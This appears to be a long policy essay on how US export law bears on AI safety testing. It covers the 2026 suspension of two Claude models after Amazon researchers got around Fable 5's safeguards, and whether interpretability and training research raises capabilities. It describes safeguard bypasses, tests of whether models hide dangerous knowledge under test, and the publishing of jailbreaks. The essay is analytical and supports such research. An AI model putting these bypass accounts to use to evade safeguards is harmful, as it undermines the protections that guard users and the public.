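The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom for large amounts of computing power. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The volume counts as significant above 12 million points on BIS's scale of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

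This control depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on the student's nationality. BIS takes the same approach to chip sales. In May 2026 it confirmed that the licence requirement applies to companies from these countries wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). The university could therefore keep renting its chips in the United States, but if its partner were a Chinese company renting a large cluster in Norway, the cluster's owner might need a licence.

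### Biological and chemical tests

Suppose the team also wants to know whether the model hides dangerous knowledge when a prompt looks like a test. The researchers ask it about biological weapons and record the answers. Specialists at AI companies now routinely ask models to design pathogen sequences, write laboratory protocols or solve problems that a weapon-maker would face, and they record how easily a tester can get round the safeguards.

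Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that such tests can break export law even when an American company runs them entirely in the United States. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and showing them controlled information is a deemed export. The EAR cover, for example, unpublished information on how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or the poison ricin. Some of this information can be shared without a licence if the recipient is from a member of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate their controls against chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member, so the team might need a licence to show the student an answer that a British colleague could read without one.

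The ITAR are stricter. They cover chemical warfare agents and biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. They also cover the related "technical data", which can include an informal conversation about how a model could help someone weaponise anthrax. Sharing such data with almost any foreign person requires the State Department's permission. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these do not cover controlled information about biological agents, so sharing it with the British colleague would require permission too.

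The exclusion helps little here because responsible researchers would not publish a working method for making a weapon, and the company could not use the ITAR version anyway.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that permission can take a month or more, while companies often try to finish their tests within weeks. Both agencies can grant authorisations that last several years, but only for named recipients. A company can avoid the problem by using only American testers, but it would then lose some of the most qualified people.

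A tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might also fear that she has broken the rule against "supporting" biological weapons by helping to design one. Bloomfield and colleagues think that the rule should not apply to good-faith testing. This seems the more natural reading, since the tester is not helping anyone who wants a weapon, but BIS has not confirmed it.

It is unclear how much testing these rules have prevented. Bloomfield and colleagues cite no case of the government punishing anyone for a safety test. Their best evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI has a commercial interest in lighter rules, although it was asking for permission to do more testing. The law may also encourage some testing. A developer could be liable if its public model gives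 controlled information to foreign users, so it has a good reason to check beforehand what the model will reveal.

### Who exports a model's answer?

Whether export law controls a piece of information usually depends on its content, not on who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's answer can therefore be controlled in the same way as an engineer's drawing. It describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. An expert who had classified military items for the State Department judged that every model gave answers that would probably count as technical data under the ITAR for at least one category of military item. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

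The tests show that the question is no longer hypothetical. But nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were right, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests because the institute has not disclosed the categories.

A model's answer is often exempt when it repeats training text, because most of that text is public. But a model can also combine scattered facts into a set of instructions that nobody has published. An answer to one person's question is also not "published" merely because anyone can use the model, since only that person receives it.

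The law is less clear about who the exporter is. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. The foreign user cannot be the exporter, because the user is the recipient. According to Just Security, the best candidate is the company that built and runs the model, because it decides who has access and what safeguards to use. The company could even be liable for an answer that a user got by getting around those safeguards, because the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent. BIS's lenient opinions on remote software offer little protection, since they assume that the user receives no controlled technology.

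This reasoning works best when one company both develops a model and runs it. In the example, the company made the model but the university is running it on rented chips. If an American researcher asks the question and then shows the student the answer, the researcher has released it to her. If the student types the question herself, the exporter might be the university, which gave her access, or the company, which trained and supplied the model. The university seems more likely because it controls day-to-day access. Open-weight models are harder still because a user abroad can run one on a private computer, without any American sending the answer.

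According to Just Security, neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on these questions. For models that a laboratory uses internally, Just Security recommends a technology control plan, which defence contractors and universities already use for other sensitive work. Under such a plan, the university could let only US citizens and permanent residents run the weapons tests, log every answer, and have someone check the log before the student sees any of it.

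## What did the 2026 controls on two Claude models show?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. It used an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that a named transaction or item now needs a licence. Such a letter can cover a model or method that is not on the control list, so work that loses the fundamental research exclusion can suddenly need a licence.

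### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, which develops Claude, released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and that officials had not objected.

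Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon took the findings to the administration on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

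Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any destination, or to any "'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

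On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026)).

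### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic acknowledges that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how much that matters.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have imposed controls if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

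Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In later tests, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no help they couldn't already get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

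The public evidence on this flaw favours Anthropic. The company named the models it tested, while officials described the danger in general terms. However, Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and ran the comparison itself, and Moussouris received the report from Anthropic.

But the government may have been worried about more than this flaw. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that no safeguards are likely to stop every bypass. An official could reasonably see a small bypass as a warning that someone would find a worse one, but that risk was just as great on 9 June, when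 the government let the release go ahead.

### The two legal grounds

Before 2026, Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that these letters often came before broader public restrictions. The letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new regulation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

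Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018**, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of "any item subject to the EAR". BIS can do this when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

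He did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights, which was still law at the time.

### Is a model "technology"?

Under the EAR, technology is information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick never identified that item. The firm adds that Commerce had previously treated a model's weights or source code, never the model itself, as the subject of controls.

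The objection is weakest for the weights. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. Ordinary users never receive the weights, but the government might argue that some of the model's answers to them are technology, because they contain information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. That argument is better, but it would justify controls on particular answers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

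Section 744.22(b) also covers software, so BIS might not need to show that a model is technology to control shipments abroad. Whether a model is technology matters more for foreign people inside the United States, because a deemed export has to involve technology or source code.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter is hard to reconcile with BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS also explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

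The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. With much work, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If that possibility does not create an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should.

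*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for having such a power, but not for thinking Commerce already has it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the existing law fell short. Even BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips does not depend on treating a customer's remote use as an export.

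### Can a rule about certain countries support a worldwide ban?

Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in listed countries. Lutnick applied it to every country and every foreign person, including a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

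The risk of diversion might justify controls that reach beyond China, because diversion often runs through third countries. A Chinese agency could open an account in Portugal, so a ban on China alone may achieve little when a company can't tell who its users are. But this doesn't explain why the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

Section 4817(b)(1) concerns a kind of technology, so it may fit a worldwide control better, but it raises a procedural problem. In a June letter from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute's next paragraph requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler's testimony a month later suggests that Commerce had not, at least for the interagency part.

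### The lawsuit

No court has answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*), asking the judge to cancel the order and arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

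Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Companies in its position will often do the same, because they may lose more from a few weeks without their main product than they would gain from a favourable ruling. So BIS could use the power several more times before any judge rules on it.

### Why a letter can reach a model but not a paper

Suppose BIS wants to stop foreigners from getting a piece of AI research, and assume that its reading of section 744.22(b) is correct. Whether it can use a letter depends on whether the research is subject to the EAR:

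1. The power covers any item subject to the EAR. The item does not need its own ECCN, so a model or method in the residual category EAR99 is within reach.
2. A model whose weights the developer keeps secret is subject to the EAR. So is a finding that its owner has decided not to publish, if it counts as technology or software.
3. BIS can write to the owner, name the model or finding, and require a licence from that moment. It has to find an unacceptable risk of diversion, but doesn't have to publish its evidence.
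4. A published paper is not subject to the EAR. Nor is a draft that reports fundamental research, if its authors are free to publish it and intend to. The power in section 744.22(b) therefore does not cover either of them.

Section 4817(b)(1) is statutory, but Commerce implements controls under it through the EAR, so the same exclusions should apply unless BIS amends them.

Keeping a finding confidential out of caution can bring it under export control, as with the study of a dangerous bacterium. BIS could have required a licence before Amazon shared any technology in a confidential report with a security researcher in London, but not if Amazon had posted the whole method online.

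Fable 5 seems unlikely to have qualified for the exemption for published software, though Harvard Law Review suggests it might have because so many people could use it. Anyone could buy access, but nobody was free to download the model and pass it on, and the EAR's definition of "published" requires that freedom. BIS could therefore restrict a model that its developer keeps behind safeguards but not an equally capable open-weight model that anyone can download and modify.

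The exclusion also protects a paper but not the experiments behind it. A Canadian researcher in Toronto who was testing Fable 5's behaviour could publish everything she had learned by 12 June but could not run another test until July.

### What it meant for foreign safety researchers

The letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees wherever they worked. Axios reported that many foreign-born workers at the company needed access to the models, though some were presumably exempt as citizens or green-card holders. Rozenshtein warned that the order could shut out some of the people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

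The exemption of 26 June only partly solved this. According to the text quoted by Axios, it let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For four more days, the company's foreign engineers could not legally use Fable 5, the version whose safeguards needed repair, even though they could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Outside testers faced the same barrier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* lists the British government's AI Security Institute among the groups that had tested the model's safeguards before release. As a foreign body, the institute would have needed a licence to continue testing.

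Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer (2026) reports. If it can sort its users by nationality, it could comply with a similar order by excluding only foreigners. American customers would have less reason to complain, but foreign researchers would lose access just as they did in June.

### Who would report a flaw now?

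Researchers who find a way around a model's safeguards usually hope the developer will fix it, as Anthropic did in June. It trained a new classifier, a smaller system that screens requests and answers, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

But the report also led to a worldwide shutdown, and people who find flaws in the future will know that. An employee may hesitate to put a flaw in writing if doing so could take the company's main product off the market. An academic may worry about losing access to the model she studies. A competitor might have a reason to exaggerate a small flaw. These are inferences from the incentives, and nobody has shown that the June letter caused a researcher to keep quiet. The letter may also have encouraged developers to take reports more seriously, since officials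 say that a quicker response from Anthropic would have prevented the controls.

Much depends on whether people can predict how the government will react to a finding. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. Anthropic's proposal would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The scale would not bind the government, though. Anthropic has also promised to notify officials of significant bypasses, so someone who reports a serious flaw to the company should expect the government to hear about it.

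### Export controls as a threat

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says it creates no mandatory licensing. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure.

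In an August letter, five senators objected to this way of governing AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked which legal powers the administration would use to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States, and how it would distinguish an isolated bypass from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

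In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further than Kessler. When asked, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he cited the June letter as proof that the government would act (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Section 744.22(b) requires a risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence, and a company's refusal to cooperate does not by itself create that risk. If the government sends another such letter, the company that receives it could quote Michael in court as evidence that the stated risk was a pretext.

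## Do interpretability and training papers make models more capable?

An is-informed letter can cover an unpublished training method but not a published paper, so it matters how much published papers help other developers. Safety research can make models more capable in several ways. Learning how a model works inside may help someone design a better one. A tool that shows why a model fails helps its developers fix the problem. A method for making a model do what people want also makes it more useful to them.

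There are examples of all of these, but there is strong evidence of large gains only from training methods. The gains from interpretability have so far been small or hard to trace, and much of the worry about it is based on argument rather than evidence.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos) is the best-known case of interpretability feeding into a new architecture. Almost all language models are Transformers, which use attention to weigh how relevant every earlier word is to each word in a text, so their computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text. Their computation grows almost in proportion to length, but in 2022 they were noticeably worse at predicting text.

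In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why, using tests from interpretability research. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had studied "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. They argued that these heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Fu and colleagues used two toy versions of this skill. In one, the model must recall the symbol that came after a special marker. In the other, it sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must give the number that belongs to a letter.

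A small model with attention scored 100% on both tests. The better of two existing state space models scored 36% on the first and 86% on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event and comparing words across a text. They designed a new layer to supply both, and a model using it scored 100% and 99.8% on the same tests.

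They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better):

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Older state space model | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Older state space model with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

The H3 hybrid beat the Transformer by a full point, but the older design, given the same two attention layers, also beat the Transformer, by 0.8. The insight from interpretability therefore greatly improved pure state space models but made very little difference to the winning hybrid. The hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a Transformer of similar size, but this speed comes from the running summary, which earlier state space models had too. The work also drew only partly on interpretability, since Fu and colleagues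 credit the letter-and-number test to a 2016 paper.

Tri Dao, who co-wrote the H3 paper, and Albert Gu drew on H3 for Mamba, an architecture they published in December 2023. They tested Mamba, like H3, on an induction-head task. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. The research on induction heads has therefore probably had some influence on commercial models, but nobody can say how much because so many other inventions also contributed to them.

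### The argument about when to publish

H3 worried some safety researchers, and it helped prompt a 2023 argument by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan about when to publish interpretability research. They thought there was no general answer. It depends on how easily a finding advances alignment compared with how easily it advances capabilities. They would publish work with little capability potential widely, and at first show work with a lot of it only to a few trusted people and organisations. (Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, preferred a large community that shared its findings only among its members.)

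Their main reason for concern was that understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve. They accepted that this had hardly happened yet with neural networks, where most progress had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error. But that may only be because interpretability could do so little in 2023. If a tool's value for capabilities grows along with its value for alignment, interpretability research will start to advance capabilities at about the time it becomes useful for alignment.

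Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a few publishing decisions account for most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers tell us little about what a major one would do. This is plausible, but it makes their worry hard to test, because any track record of harmless papers would be weak evidence against it.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online post about H3, treats the risk of advancing capabilities as a strong reason not to publish most good interpretability research, though it also calls the downside of secrecy "really high". Chan replied that other researchers had also credited interpretability for their advances, but none of these had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or held up as models grew. Chan did not conclude that publishing was always safe, since one lasting advance could matter a great deal.

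Mamba has weakened that reply a little. The reply also relies on public information, and the companies with the strongest models now reveal little about how they build them.

Another participant in the same discussion argued that a general insight into neural networks will mostly help capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment and capabilities are easier to improve. This participant concluded that researchers should concentrate on narrower topics, such as how a model represents values. Someone else replied that if capabilities are easy to improve, capabilities researchers already have plenty of options, so one more may add little, whereas a single workable idea could help alignment a lot. Neither side offered data that would settle this.

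### What counts as interpretability?

The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts has made the case for interpretability's usefulness to people who doubt that it improves models at all. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists H3 among the successes, along with several others:

- In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way of seeing what an image-recognition network responds to, and used it to find a classifier that beat the best existing ones.
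- Researchers discovered that some image models were using unimportant patches of a picture as scratch space. They added blank slots, called register tokens, for the models to use instead, and the models improved.
- Researchers who studied how Transformers keep track of word order found limits in the original method and designed better ones, which helped make today's very long prompts possible.

If Potts is right about word order, analysis of this kind has contributed to nearly every current language model. But Potts counts informal study of how models learn and behave as interpretability, and the word-order example, the biggest success, depends on that broad definition. By that definition, an engineer who works out why a model does badly on long documents is doing interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan were writing about the narrower attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal mechanisms,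 and H3 is still the main example of that work making models more capable.

Potts also thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o model became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and standing instructions, without any known help from interpretability. This fits Hobbhahn and Chan's suspicion that the benefits for safety and capabilities would arrive together.

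The capability question seems to have become less prominent among safety researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, groups the field's risks under false confidence, failures in deployment, malicious exploitation and wasted resources, with no heading for capability gains.

### Interpretability tools in training

More recent experiments use interpretability tools to train models, which makes the tools' effects easier to measure. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a model's own internal activity to teach it to make fewer false claims. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and used Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

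1. Gemma answers factual questions at length, and a stronger model with web access marks which of its claims are false.
2. The researchers train probes, small classifiers that learn to predict those verdicts from Gemma's internal activity alone.
3. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and training adjusts Gemma to earn higher scores.

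The trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when combined with probes that monitor it as it writes and a procedure that picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction. By itself, it made 10% fewer. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, falling two points on a test of general knowledge and rising less than one on school mathematics.

Gemma did not become more capable in general, although customers would pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. The larger uplift may come from cheaper training. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using the stronger model instead would have cost about $344,000. If probes can also judge other qualities that are expensive to check, they could make a lot of training cheaper. Prasad and colleagues suggest trying them on flattery and long-winded code, but have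 tested the method on only one problem so far.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, covers a wider range of uses. The team used sparse autoencoders, small analysis networks like the one in the earlier university example, to identify features of a model's internal activity. In one case, a model answered an English question partly in Chinese. The team traced this to a Chinese-language feature that became more active just before such switches, and fixed the problem by suppressing it. They then designed a training method that keeps such features less active, so the model switches languages less often without anyone intervening.

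They also used the features to choose safety training data. Trained on 8,000 ordinary safety examples, a Qwen model correctly handled 71.75% of a mix of harmful and harmless requests. When the team replaced half of these examples with ones written to activate safety features that the original data had missed, the score rose to 77.75%, close to the 78.75% the model reached with 120,000 ordinary examples.

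Ordinary safety training had cut the model's mathematics score from 79.0 to 73.7, while the version with the new examples scored 77.0. The tool therefore restored most of the ability lost in safety training and added little new ability.

*Qwen-Scope* also shows how these methods cross borders. It builds on techniques that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023 and 2024, including an OpenAI method for reducing the number of features that never activate. American export controls did not prevent this, because the papers were public. A Chinese developer now has better debugging tools as a result, and so do safety researchers everywhere, because the Qwen team released its tools openly.

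Both projects demonstrated their methods on fairly small models. They give good evidence that interpretability can make a model more reliable and its training more efficient, but they do not show that it has helped anyone build a frontier model.

### Learning from human feedback

Training methods have a much clearer record. The classic example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on it.

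In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter model trained the same way to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

People's preference for the new models' answers doesn't show that the models were more capable. They did slightly worse on some standard tests, so the method probably brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had. Still, anyone who read the paper learned how to make a small model whose answers people preferred to those of a model over a hundred times its size. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained with similar methods, and learning from feedback became a routine step for developers. The paper remains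 the strongest example of alignment research with a large capability uplift.

### Training models to reason

Newer training methods have produced large gains on hard problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 and described its training method. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Using only this method, DeepSeek raised a model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

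Other developers took up the method quickly:

- **January 2025.** Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles.
- **March 2025.** ByteDance and Tsinghua University published an improved version with code. On the same competition, it beat DeepSeek's result for a model of the same size with half as many training steps.
- **June 2025.** The Chinese company MiniMax published a variant called CISPO.
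- **October 2025.** A large study of how such training scales adopted CISPO as part of its recommended recipe, ScaleRL.
- **February 2026.** Prasad and colleagues reported using both ScaleRL and CISPO to reduce Gemma's false claims.

So a published training method can spread to other groups within weeks or months. In the last case, capabilities research also helped a safety project, which people tend to forget can happen when they discuss only how safety research helps capabilities.

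R1 is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the paper. DeepSeek released the model's weights as well as its method, so their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI had already demonstrated a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described comparable systems in the same week. Once competitors know that something is possible, keeping the method secret may delay them by only a few months.

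DeepSeek, ByteDance and MiniMax all meant to make models more capable, so their success is weak evidence about safety papers in general. It does suggest that a paper makes models much more capable when it contains a complete recipe that other developers can apply to models they already have. InstructGPT contains such a recipe, unlike the research on induction heads.

### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

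Case histories depend on which cases people remember. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a more systematic answer. They asked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones, and measured this as follows:

1. They took 26 chat models and twelve general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread.
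2. They used principal component analysis to find the set of weights, one per test, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. A model's capability score is its weighted total: *w*₁ × (result on test 1) + … + *w*₁₂ × (result on test 12). This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the table.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

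They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. These are some of the main results:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people like (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
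| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting one kind of automated attack on safeguards (GCG) | −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not just agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Several safety benchmarks therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than capability tests usually do with each other. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the benchmarks they studied largely measured capability. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on these benchmarks and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

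The choice of measure can decide the result. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another common measure had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score adds the error in the model's confidence to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. The other measure omits that term.

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study on current models. The closest later work, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. General-knowledge scores correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting attacks on safeguards. Adding more models, for a total of about 40, changed the last two correlations to −0.16 and 0.34, though with samples this small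 the changes could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they tested eighteen. Correlations of 0.8 across 26 models, like the highest ones in *Safetywashing*, are unlikely to be due to chance, but the weaker ones, such as −0.28, are less reliable.

Other recent benchmarks also show that more capable models do not reliably behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on safety.

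"Safety" may not be a single quality either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* to compare nine of the benchmarks that did not simply track capability. Most correlated only weakly with one another, except for the three that test attacks on safeguards.

### What correlations cannot say about a paper

A high correlation in the *Safetywashing* table means that more capable models tend to score better on a benchmark. It does not mean that a technique for raising the score will make a model more capable, so the table does not show which research is dangerous to publish. Someone could improve a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it to avoid a few hundred common misconceptions, without making it better at mathematics or programming. *Safetywashing* goes too far when it concludes from two benchmarks that many methods for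 supervising stronger models "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement", because it tested the benchmarks and not the methods. It also left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks.

A better test of a technique is to apply it to one model and measure both safety and capability before and after, as Prasad and colleagues did with Gemma. Journals and conferences could routinely ask for this test, which would detect capability gains from methods like the one behind InstructGPT. It would not have detected the link between induction heads and H3, because Olsson and colleagues were explaining how existing models worked. The capability gain came later, when other people read their explanation and built H3.

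## Do published red-teaming results help attackers or defenders?

Most red-teaming papers would pass a before-and-after test of capability. But publishing a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, can help people misuse the model (misuse uplift). How much it helps them depends on who can use the finding and whether anyone can fix the flaw. If the developer hosts the model and can update it, publishing a jailbreak after the fix probably helps defenders more than attackers. If people have already downloaded the weights, no fix will reach every copy, though the limited evidence suggests that ready-made tools help attackers more than papers do.

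### Who gains from a disclosure?

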